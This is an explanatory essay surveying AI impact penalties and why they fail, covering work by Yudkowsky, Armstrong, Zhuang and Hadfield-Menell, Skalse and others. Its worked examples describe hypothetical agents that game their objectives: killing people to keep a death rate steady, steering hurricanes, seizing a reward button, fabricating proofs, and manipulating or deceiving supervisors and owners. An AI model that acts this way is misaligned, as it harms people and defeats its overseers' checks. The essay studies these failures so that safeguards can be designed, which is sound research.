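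A plan that escapes the penalty may be harmless, such as a better way of running the chillers. In the happiness story, every substitute does harm because controlling people's brains both earns the score and causes the harm. With the hot water, the agent can use any convenient place to put it, and the damage depends on what is there. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect gaps, but estimating the damage requires something more exact, such as the theorem on objectives that omit some of what people value.

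Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, thinks the problem counts against impact penalties as a whole. An agent with a penalty may still optimize very hard for something that isn't exactly what people want. Some impact measures have fixed one problem but created another under strong optimization, so Demski worries about new measures even when nobody can find a specific flaw in them. Demski would welcome a perfect measure, but a slightly wrong one can make an agent less safe than it would be without any, as in the cooling example, where the agent with no penalty ran the chillers.

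Demski prefers mild optimization, a family of designs in which the agent does not try to get the highest score it can. One such design, a quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction of plans. Suppose there are 1,000 equally ordinary plans, and the one with the highest score exploits a loophole. A maximizer always picks that plan, while a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth picks it one time in 100. Demski admits that a mild optimizer might cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one, but thinks negligence is the easier problem to solve.

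That seems right for rare and contrived loopholes, but it is less convincing for damage that comes with ordinary plans. If 50 of the 100 best ways to cool a building warm a river, the quantilizer warms the river half the time. Demski also notes that neither approach removes the need for a separate way to get an agent to do what people want.

### Whether anyone would build such an agent

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, mostly agreed with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital, but doubted that the argument applies to anything people will build. A system that maximizes some goal, with an ad hoc penalty to rule out bad solutions, looks "totally doomed" to Christiano, who expects reasonable designers to see that too and to work on designs that succeed or that fail for subtler reasons. Christiano argues that anyone who wants something they can't define explicitly has to build a system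 that does not maximize an explicit definition. Christiano suspects that many AI researchers who dismiss the problem have this in mind and don't expect sophisticated AI to be an agent with an explicit goal.

Yudkowsky wondered whether he and Christiano's real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. He expected that such agents would. He thought Christiano would point to approval-directed agents, which choose actions according to how highly a human overseer would rate them. Yudkowsky bet these would also turn out to maximize once someone worked out the design in more detail. He promised to edit the article to say that the problem arises from searching for a maximum in rich domains where nobody can specify values exactly.

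If Christiano is right, his reply limits Yudkowsky's argument but does little to defend impact penalties against it, since u − μR is itself an explicit score with a penalty subtracted. The best defence of R is that it is much less ad hoc than a list of drugs, but its designers still have to choose the features it tracks. Researchers do build agents like this on a small scale, such as the SafeLife player that Turner and colleagues trained, though Christiano could fairly answer that a research experiment is not a plan for controlling advanced AI.

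### Learning the rule behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong proposes keeping the patches but having the agent treat them as examples. A cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds a rule each time. The robot would do better to infer from these rules that it shouldn't break vases. Some learning is necessary anyway, because even the first rule has to cover white vases in every location and lighting.

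Armstrong hopes for much wider generalization than this. An agent given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples would be rich enough, and whether the agent might learn to manipulate the human instead.

In a comment on the post, tristanm gives a reason for optimism. Neural networks that recognize images generalize well to pictures they have never seen, even when they have enough capacity to memorize their training examples. Memorizing takes a more complex model, and training tends to find smooth, simple ones first. Learning that white vases matter and blue ones don't would also take a more complex model. If an agent learned its reward in the same way and remained uncertain about it, it would judge that plans similar to heavily penalized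 ones were not worth the risk. tristanm did not know whether this would still hold for systems with practically unlimited capacity and optimization power.

Another commenter objects that Armstrong's patches are unrealistically crude. A child whose grandfather yells at them for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that they may break the other vases, and an AI with human-level understanding should be able to make the same inference. This is also a strong point against the happiness story, where the AI seems to understand human brains in detail but takes every prohibition literally. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the AI understands what the programmers meant, but that its goal contains only what they wrote.

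Simplicity can also favour the wrong concept. Replying to tristanm, a third commenter pointed out that if humans give rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" will often be the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and an agent that learns it has a reason to seize the button. In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an AI that tries to make people smile proposes to pin their lips into position, and its designers realize they should have aimed at happiness, which is much more complicated to infer. In both cases, a learner that prefers simple rules would tend to settle on the proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Armstrong later commented that he agreed with the third commenter and no longer really agreed with his own post.

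Even a rule that generalizes well on average may fail when an agent searches through many plans. If a learned rule misjudges one plan in a thousand and the agent compares a million plans, it will meet about a thousand misjudged ones. Among these, the agent will pass over the harmless plans that the rule wrongly penalizes, but it will choose a harmful plan that the rule wrongly permits if that plan outscores every harmless one. Avoiding anything that resembles a penalized plan would protect the blue vase, but it would help less against a plan that causes the same damage in a way unlike any of the examples.

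## What optimization does to features left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent that optimizes an incomplete objective hard enough is certain to damage something people value. In the paper's model, everything people value draws on the same limited resources, so an agent can score higher on its objective by taking resources from whatever that objective leaves out.

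### The model

The model describes the world by L numerical attributes, which are the things people care about. The world's total value goes up whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Raising any attribute uses resources, so a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

People in the model can't change the world themselves, so they give a robot an objective. Listing everything they care about would be impractical, so the objective includes only J of the L attributes. The robot's score rises with each of these J attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually reaches the highest score the resource constraint allows.

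Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total value is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each further point of an attribute takes more resources than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 takes 3 units, while raising it from 8 to 9 takes 17.

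Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only A and B. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As it optimizes, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls, while the system's score keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that value ended up below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes they rewarded. If no attribute can go below 0 and the score is A + B, the system finishes with A and B at about 7.07 and the other two at 0. The total value is then 14.14, whereas setting all four attributes to 5 would give the maximum of 20.

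### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

According to their Theorem 1, if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the objective omits attribute D and the robot has settled on a state where D is above its lowest possible value.

1. The robot could lower D slightly, which would free some resources.
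2. It could spend those resources on A, which is in the objective.
3. Its score would go up, because the score rises with A and does not depend on D.

The robot could therefore have done better, so this wasn't the final state after all. The same goes for any other omitted attribute.

If all four attributes start at 5, lowering D to 4 frees 9 units of resources, enough to raise A to 5.83. Total value falls by 0.17, but the robot's score rises by 0.83.

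Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not find this surprising, and they point out that the final state may not be bad. If the least diverse set of recommendations the system could make is still acceptable, people lose little when diversity falls to its minimum.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the two conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level. First, for any level of value, the set of possible states worth at least that much must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a minimum low enough that things become bad before the attribute reaches it.

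A simpler, made-up example shows what both conditions do. Two attributes, A and D, each start at 5, and their sum can be at most 10. The robot's score is A. If every point of either attribute is always worth one point of value, the robot can move points from D to A forever and the total value will stay at 10. Compactness fails because A can reach 1,000,010 while D falls to −1,000,000, and that world is still worth 10.

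Now suppose that points of an attribute above 5 are worth only half as much. Once the robot has moved k points from D to A, A is worth 5 + k/2 and D is worth 5 − k, for a total of 10 − k/2. A large enough k takes the total below any level, so the compactness condition holds. The robot stops only when D reaches its floor. Total value ends at 7.5 if the floor is 0, at 0 if the floor is −15, and at −492.5 if the floor is −1,000.

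The proof of Theorem 2 uses the exchange argument again. Compactness guarantees that, among all states worth at least, say, zero, one gives the robot its highest score. But the robot can beat that score by lowering D a little more and raising A, provided that D's floor leaves room, so its best score must lie among the states worth less than zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, a robot can optimize some incomplete objective as far as possible while total value keeps returning to a fixed level.

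Compactness tends to hold when attributes have diminishing returns. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value from raising it slightly, divided by the extra resources this uses. In the content example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so a unit of resources adds about 0.06 points of value to an attribute at 8 and 0.5 points to an attribute at 1. A robot that keeps moving resources from D to A therefore gains less value from each unit it adds to A and loses more from each unit it takes from D. The paper's Proposition 1 shows that compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises, and falls towards zero, as the attribute grows. The result also requires that value and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes, and that every attribute's resource use grows at some minimum rate.

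The floor condition is more restrictive. Once a river's fish are dead, a robot can't make things any worse for them. The loss in the content example is also limited. Its constraint makes sense only for attributes of 0 or more, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing D below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. With A and B rewarded equally, the final total can't fall below 14.14.

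### Adding an impact penalty

The exchange argument also applies to an agent with an impact penalty that leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not make the following calculation, which adds a penalty to their content example. All four attributes start at 5, so their squares add up to exactly 100 and total value is 20. None can fall below 0. The robot earns reward for A, the penalty tracks B and C, and nothing tracks D. The robot maximizes

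U = A − μ(|B − 5| + |C − 5|)

If μ is large, the robot keeps B and C at 5, which takes up 50 of the 100 units of resources. Only A earns anything, so the robot puts the other 50 units into A, which raises A to √50 (about 7.07) and reduces D to 0.

| A | D | Total value | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.74 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 17.07 | 0 |

Total value falls to about 17.07, and the penalty stays at zero throughout. Once μ is above about 0.71, the penalty keeps B and C fixed. At the end of the process, lowering B slightly would raise A by only 0.71 times the reduction in B, so with a higher μ the penalty would exceed the gain. Raising μ further does not protect D. If the penalty also counted changes in A, a μ above 1 would keep the robot from acting at all, but a μ between 0.71 and 1 would still let it reduce D to 0.

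The penalty helps here. Without it, the robot would put everything into A, which would reach 10 while the other attributes fell to 0, for a total value of 10. In the cooling example, by contrast, the penalty made the agent choose a worse plan. Part of the reason for the difference is that the content robot is rewarded for every increase in A. Suppose instead that it were rewarded only for getting A to 7.07. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to prefer one source of resources over another. If it took equal amounts from B, C and D, each would fall to 4.08 and total value would be 19.32. With the penalty, it would take everything from D, and total value would be 17.07. So the penalty can limit how much a robot takes overall, but it also makes the robot take from the untracked attribute first.

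### Holding every other attribute still

In this small example, designers could track D too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of that remedy in their Proposition 2. They assume that the robot keeps every attribute outside its objective at its starting level. The robot's score for a state is the total value people would assign if those attributes were at their starting levels. Because the attributes do stay there, the score equals the total value, and any gain for the robot is an equal gain for people.

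If all four attributes start at 5, keeping B, C and D fixed leaves no resources to raise A, so the robot does nothing and total value stays at 20. The restriction is more useful when there are resources to spare. If A starts at 1 and the others at 5, total value is 16 and 24 units of resources are unused. A robot that keeps B, C and D fixed will raise A to 5, bringing the total to 20. A robot that keeps only B and C fixed will again end with A at 7.07 and D at 0, for a total of 17.07. An operator who compared this with the original 16 would see an improvement, even though the robot had destroyed the community's well-being and given up most of the possible gain.

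Proposition 2 requires the restriction to cover every attribute that people value but the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this set as presumably large and unknown, and expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly. They cite the penalties of Armstrong and Levinstein and of Krakovna and colleagues as early attempts. The proposition shows what a penalty without gaps would achieve, but not how to build one. Keeping these attributes fixed also rules out some good trades, such as giving up a little of an abundant attribute for more of a scarce one. The paper recovers these trades in theory by also letting people update the objective as the robot works.

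The proposition also assumes that the robot values the mentioned attributes exactly as people do. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when this assumption fails. They credit the question to Neth, who objected in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the original model covers only objectives that omit attributes. An objective can instead depend on every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

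Cross and colleagues' main theorem on this says that for any state where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some objective that increases with every attribute leads a strong optimizer there. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, even if satisfaction falls to zero. They stress that they show only that such objectives exist, and that they can't say how likely training is to produce one.

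An impact penalty can also give a feature the wrong weight. If the penalty on the content robot gives D a weight of 0.5 and B and C a weight of 1, the robot lowers D to 3.16 and raises A to 6.32, for a total value of 19.49. In this case, tracking D at half weight prevents most of the loss that would come from not tracking it at all.

### When two objectives can disagree

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems depend on a particular kind of world, with diminishing returns and a shared budget. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, instead asked when improving a proxy could ever make things worse by the true standard. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions in each situation. Two reward functions are hackable if there is some pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders:

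J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards that policy π can expect under each function.

Leaving something out does not always make a proxy hackable. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns reward for only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms is better by the proxy and worse for the owner. If it earns reward for only the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. In this setting, a proxy avoids being hackable only if the details it omits, taken together, matter no more than any single detail it includes.

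This safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom gives no credit for the kitchen. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else earns 0.6 from the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.5 from the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

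Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that two reward functions are hackable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. The theorem holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank the policies differently and neither is constant, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly the best possible, or only those that are almost free of randomness, because both groups contain open sets.

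In Theorem 2, they claim that for any finite list of policies, there is a proxy that can't be hacked and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem. The theorem fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line, because a proxy can then only keep the true reward's ranking of the policies, reverse it or make them all equal.

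The same paper extends the impossibility result to world models. Even if an agent has exactly the right reward, an inaccurate world model will rank some pair of policies the wrong way round in any set of policies that contains an open set, unless it ranks them all correctly or treats them all as equal. The paper found no general guarantee like Theorem 2 for finite lists of policies, but it does bound how large the reversals can be. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, and the agent looks about H steps ahead, then whenever the model reverses two policies, either the true difference in their value or the difference the model predicts is at most about δH². For a 10-step horizon and an error of 0.001, that is 0.1 out of a possible total of 10. Small errors in a world model may therefore be tolerable over short horizons.

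These theorems are less damaging to impact penalties than they may look. They apply to a penalized objective only if the penalty can be written as a reward for each state and action. Armstrong and Levinstein's R, which takes the largest difference between two sets of probabilities, does not have that form. Where the theorems do apply, nearly every objective counts as hackable. This includes both a penalty that ignores D entirely and one whose weight on D is off by 1%, although the two could lead to very different amounts of damage.

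Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even when the agent would never find the policy that the proxy undervalues, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which hacking occurs only if the proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy and optimizing the proxy does worse than that policy. If we set aside the correlation requirement and use doing nothing as the reference policy, the content robot's behavior counts as hacking when total value falls from 20 to 17.07 but not when it rises from 16 to 17.07, even though the robot has driven D to 0 in both cases.

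### Where real agents depart from the model

The exchange argument depends on attributes competing for resources. If community well-being had its own resources, lowering it would free nothing for ad revenue, and the robot would have no reason to lower it or protect it. Well-being might also help revenue, since users may leave a site whose community has become hostile. A robot that earns reward from ads would then have a reason to keep well-being up, at least to a point. The model excludes this case by assuming that raising any attribute uses resources.

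The scarce resource can also be the agent's own effort. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesizes that training compresses many valued features into a simple score, so that very different outputs can score the same. A flawed grader might give a valid proof and a fabricated one equal marks, and training would then favour the fabrication if it takes less computation. If the hypothesis is right, an agent may neglect an untracked feature because preserving it takes effort, even where no physical resource is at stake.

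Real tasks often have an end, but the model's robot can always increase its score by raising A. If raising A above 6 added nothing to the content robot's score, it could stop with D at 3.74 and total value at 19.74. This supports Armstrong and Levinstein's choice of a task score with an upper limit. But a score that approaches its limit without ever reaching it still rises a little with each extra point of A, so a thorough enough optimizer would keep lowering D.

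Real agents also don't optimize perfectly, which matters because much of the damage comes late. In the table above, gaining the last 0.07 points of A lowers D by a full point. A robot that stopped at 7 would get about 99% of the highest possible A and avoid nearly a third of the loss.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader case for limiting capability. They prove that, under certain conditions, when agents pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, catastrophe results from extraordinary competence, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, an incompetent coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get any software change accepted, let alone bring down the grid. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Their proof assumes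 that the objective carries no information about the environment beyond what the designer wants. Many impact penalties break that assumption because their baselines depend on the particular environment, so the result is suggestive for impact penalties but does not directly apply to them.

An inefficient agent may waste most of what it takes from untracked features, so the damage to them can be far larger than its reward would suggest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that gives up a huge amount of an attribute its reward omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. If people have to plan for the worst such robot, the best they can do is switch it off immediately. To prove that a robot can be useful under human supervision, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume that it is efficient, so that any resources it takes from one attribute go to another.

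## Ways large effects escape the count

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot's objective lacks some of the things people value. In practice, a penalty can miss a large effect for several reasons, such as sensors that are too coarse or a designer's decision to exempt some effects so that the agent can do anything useful. Some of the many examples researchers have proposed are hidden effects in the sense defined earlier. In others, the measure tracks every relevant feature, but the penalty is still low.

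### Gas in the room

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, has pointed out that an agent's limited senses can help an impact measure. If the agent, like a person, can't see molecules, it can't tell their arrangements apart, so the penalty ignores their movements. But people can't see some poisonous gases, so an agent with only human senses could fill a room with one, and a penalty that tracked the room's visible contents would stay at zero.

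The gas is a hidden effect, at least until someone in the room collapses. If the penalty also tracks people's health, an agent with a gas detector can predict the collapse and will be penalized for it, even though nobody listed the gas as a variable. An agent without a detector receives no penalty, because its faulty world model does not predict the collapse.

It therefore makes sense to give the agent detailed observations for prediction but keep the penalty's features coarse. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Krakovna suggested making the state description as coarse as possible while keeping every difference that matters to people. It would distinguish a green vase from a red one if someone preferred green, but ignore the exact positions of the vase's molecules. To apply this rule, designers have to know which differences matter.

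### A constant death rate

*Low impact* imagines an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI represents the world's death rate as a single quantity. A cure would lower it, so the AI kills enough other people to keep the rate where it was.

Suppose 1,000 people a year die in a town, 200 of them from cancer, and the impact measure is the difference between the year's deaths and 1,000. Curing cancer has an impact of 200. Curing cancer and killing 200 healthy people has an impact of 0, so the AI prefers the second plan at any positive penalty weight if both plans earn the same task reward. The measure tracks the number of deaths but not who dies, so the killings are a hidden effect.

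Counting only total deaths hides the killings, but the AI has a reason to kill because the measure penalizes departures from the baseline. If the measure counted each cause of death separately, the second plan would have an impact of 400, from 200 fewer cancer deaths and 200 more deaths of other kinds. The AI would no longer gain by killing healthy people, but it could still reduce its impact to zero by keeping the cure secret, so that the same patients died as before. This would hide nothing from the measure, since the world would match the baseline in every detail. Daniel Filan's collection of test cases for impact penalties includes a milder version in which an AI paints a car pink and then tricks the owner into not noticing.

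A stepwise baseline removes the motive to kill people, because once the cure is in use, the lower death rate becomes the default and killing would count as a departure from it. But a total can still hide harm that the AI had no motive to cause. If a new drug cures 200 cancer patients and gives 200 other people fatal strokes, the death rate doesn't change, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to look for a safer drug under either baseline.

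### Hurricanes, elections and poison

In one of Filan's cases, an AI has to cool a data centre. Almost anything it does changes which hurricanes form, but their total number stays about the same. The AI could steer the hurricanes into industrial countries and destroy those countries' ability to emit the greenhouse gases that make the data centre hard to cool. A penalty on the number of hurricanes would be about the same for this plan as for ordinary cooling.

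Counting finer details creates the opposite problem. Because the weather is chaotic, tiny differences soon grow into large ones, and any action eventually moves nearly all the air molecules. According to *low impact*, an AI that is already disturbing the weather as much as possible has no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose. In a made-up example, ordinary cooling earns a task reward of 10 and steering hurricanes earns 11. Both have an impact of 100, while doing nothing has zero reward and zero impact. The AI steers hurricanes if the penalty weight μ is below 0.11 and does nothing if it is above 0.11, so no weight makes it choose ordinary cooling.

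Lindner and colleagues describe this dilemma for chaotic environments in general. They consider it serious when ordinary actions, such as moving around, set off the chaos. If only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, a penalty can discourage them with little downside. The deliberate hurricane changes the tracked features enormously, so it is not strictly a hidden effect, but the harmless plan changes them just as much.

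Armstrong and Levinstein deal with chaos by comparing probabilities. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of being in a hurricane's path this year. An AI that stirs the air without knowing what will follow still estimates the chance at 1%, so its impact on this variable is zero. If it deliberately steers a hurricane to the city, the chance rises to nearly 100% and the impact is about 0.99. The measure therefore counts the deliberate attack but not the AI's unpredictable effects on the weather. Naiff and Goel also want to count only predictable impact. They note that lifting a finger could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born.

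Armstrong and Levinstein want the voter's breakfast to count as low impact even though it decides the election. Under this approach, it does if the AI can't foresee the vote. But an AI that knows apricots will elect Alice and biscuits will elect Bob is choosing the winner when it chooses the breakfast. Filan doubts that this should be allowed. An AI free to settle many close calls could have a great deal of influence over important features of the world.

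On AXRP, Krakovna said that penalizing butterfly effects, which are large consequences of tiny causes in a chaotic system, and exempting them are both problematic. If a penalty exempts them, an agent can pursue its goals through them and has an incentive to do so. Penalizing them also creates strange incentives. In one example from *low impact*, an AI sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather.

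Krakovna tentatively thought that agents should avoid even beneficial butterfly effects, because they make an agent hard to understand. If Charlie wants biscuits and the agent provides apricots, the real reason may be the effect of that choice on an election. Rewarding agents for behaviour that people can understand might reduce the incentive to cause such effects. Krakovna was not sure that this would work, and added that nobody had a good definition of a butterfly effect.

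Whether an agent can exploit an exemption for butterfly effects depends on how they are defined. If a butterfly effect is one that the agent itself can't foresee, the agent can't cause it on purpose, so any effect it causes on purpose will count. Krakovna's worry applies to exemptions defined in other ways, such as by what people could have foreseen or by whether the effect travels through the weather. An AI could exploit such an exemption if it predicted the weather better than its designers did.

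*Low impact* also raises an objection to counting only foreseeable effects, asking whether an AI may release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. For example, each person in a town of a million might have a 1% chance of dying this year. If the AI's waste raises that to 1.1%, it causes about 1,000 extra deaths, but the AI can't name any of the victims. In a second plan, the AI also cleans the water of another town of the same size, lowering the risk there from 1% to 0.9%.

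| Impact measure | Poison only | Poison, with cleaner water elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any one person's risk | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Change in expected total deaths | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sum of the changes in each person's risk, ignoring signs | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The objection succeeds against a measure of the largest change in any one person's risk. A measure of expected deaths detects the poison, but the AI can offset those deaths by saving people elsewhere. Summing the absolute changes in each person's risk detects the poison in both plans, although it also penalizes the AI for cleaning the water.

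Armstrong and Levinstein's formula for R, the largest gap in the probability of any cell, would miss the poison if the variables recorded whether each person survived. Each cell would be a complete pattern of who lives and who dies, and any single pattern is so unlikely, with or without the poison, that the largest gap would be close to zero. The deaths would then be a hidden effect even though the variables included every victim. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work.

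Even the best of these measures depends on what the agent foresees. An agent that knows nothing about toxic chemicals will predict that the risk stays at 1% and pay no penalty, but people will still die. *low impact* warns that the patch seems to confuse the agent's model of the world with the world itself. Keeping agents ignorant would avoid many penalties for chaotic effects, but Lindner and colleagues reject that option because an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

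### Exempted messages and pink paint

A penalty strict enough to prevent harm might also prevent an AI from telling anyone anything. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a coherent message shows that the AI was switched on, and that people might discuss it and change their policies because of it. They therefore propose an "unsafe output channel", which exempts the content of the AI's message, O, from the penalty:

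R = max over w of | P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O) |

As before, X means that someone successfully switched the AI on, and ¬X means that they did not. If the AI is off, another system sends a random message, so there is a tiny chance that it sends O. The formula compares worlds where people received the same message from different sources.

If O is a design for a new drug, people can make the drug in both worlds, so its effects cancel out. R still includes anything else the AI did, such as copying itself to another computer. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message itself can be very dangerous, and they aim to confine the danger to it. Tracking more variables would not help. The drug could ruin every company on the Shanghai stock exchange, and R would still be zero even though the exchange's closing numbers are on their list of features. The measure tracks those features but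 exempts changes caused through O, so this case differs from an effect hidden in an untracked variable.

They also propose a narrower exemption. The AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce success, which would have a 1 in 1,000 chance without the AI. The AI can make success much more likely, but the resulting world must look like one in which the owners were lucky.

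Designers might instead exempt from the impact penalty whatever follows from completing the task. If an AI paints a car pink, the penalty should not count the car's owner noticing and enjoying the result. But if the paint consists of tiny pink machines that copy themselves, their spread also follows from painting the car, so it would be exempt too. The main difference between the two effects is that people want only the first, and an impact penalty was supposed to avoid such value judgements.

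*low impact* considers exempting only typical consequences from the count. Most ways of painting a car lead someone to notice the colour, and few lead to machines that eat bystanders. This rule works for the car but could give the wrong result for an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, because people would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if a typical shutdown released more.

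Current systems often exempt whole types of action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* does not put a price on an agent's internal reasoning or on generating text. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that recent tests for side effects in language-model agents focus on actions that change something and treat an unnecessary read as wasted effort at most. In its own test, some reads take away the agent's ability to make a change it still needs to make, and the agent cannot regain that ability within the task. Similarly, opening a competitor's sealed bid might end a bidder's right to amend their own. A penalty that depends only on what the agent writes would miss this lost option.

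### After the measured period

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures treats an AI as having low impact if nobody could later detect that it had been switched on. It takes a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years ahead, and measures how much of the data in that slice an ideal observer would need to tell. The more data the observer needs, the lower the AI's impact.

Suppose an AI buries a canister of poison that will leak in year 60. The leak happens after the measured period, so the measure does not track it. The canister is already there in year 50, and an observer with all the data would find it. But one canister leaves few traces, and an observer who sees random samples might need almost all the data to notice it. The AI would therefore appear to have had very little impact. Most delayed disasters have some cause that already exists when the measured period ends, so a cut-off is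 most harmful when the description of the world omits that cause or gives it little weight.

Penalties for agents that act step by step often cover a much shorter period. Naiff and Goel discuss an agent that chooses a policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with that of doing nothing for the same period. The penalty doesn't count anything that happens after the last step. A longer period would count more effects, but it would also give the agent a stronger incentive to reverse its old effects, which can cause severe harm if people have since made decisions based on them. Chaos also makes longer predictions less reliable.

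A stepwise baseline can also discourage an agent from preventing delayed harm. On AXRP, Krakovna described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind may then blow in and knock things over. The open door becomes the default once the agent opens it, so closing it counts as a deviation. Lindner and colleagues consider a version that predicts the damage and penalizes the agent when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door, so the agent has no incentive to prevent the damage.

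In Filan's higher-stakes version, an AI has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will leak radiation unless the AI adds the safety features. If the baseline is that the AI does nothing from now on, the baseline includes the leak, so preventing the leak counts as an impact. Partly because of such cases, Krakovna had come to prefer a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, but found none of the existing baselines satisfying.

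### Several agents, none of them responsible

*Low impact* credits Armstrong with a problem in which two AIs have the same task, and each will take over all of it if the other stops. Suppose the task involves flooding a valley. Each AI reasons that the valley would flood even if it did nothing, because the other would do the work. The chance of a flood is 100% either way, so each AI's measured impact is zero. An AI working alone could get the same result by first building its own backup.

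The flood escapes the count because the baseline is wrong, not because the effect is hidden. This can happen even if the valley's condition is on the list and the AIs predict the flood perfectly. Comparing the outcome with a world in which both AIs are off would capture the full impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a similar remedy for groups of low-impact AIs: making each one indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. They describe this as a patch for one problem and do not claim that no other patches will be needed.

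Armstrong and Levinstein also use the same reasoning to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Alice plans as if Bob were switched off, in which case the laser will miss and her coordinate will make little difference. Bob does the same, and together they hit the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein think that this would still prevent either AI from hiding something dangerous in its coordinate. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), was less sure. If people have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they can use a safe mathematical system to calculate the answer. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, even a correct coordinate might affect the world in unintended ways.

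Small effects can also add up. Suppose 1,000 machines each warm a river by 0.01°C, taking it from 15°C to 25°C, and the impact measure rounds to the nearest tenth of a degree. Without one of the machines, the river would be at 24.99°C, which rounds to 25.0°C, so each machine has a measured impact of zero.

An agent can also act through people. In one of Filan's cases, an AI would score highest if tiny robots ate the world, but making a tasty sandwich scores nearly as well. The AI could release the robots itself or persuade humans to build them. If the penalty leaves out whatever humans do, the AI can persuade them without penalty. If the penalty includes everything humans do as a result, the AI has a reason to control them, for example by manipulating a supervisor who was about to give it a high-impact task. Filan notes that an AI using any of the published methods he knew of would just make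 the sandwich.

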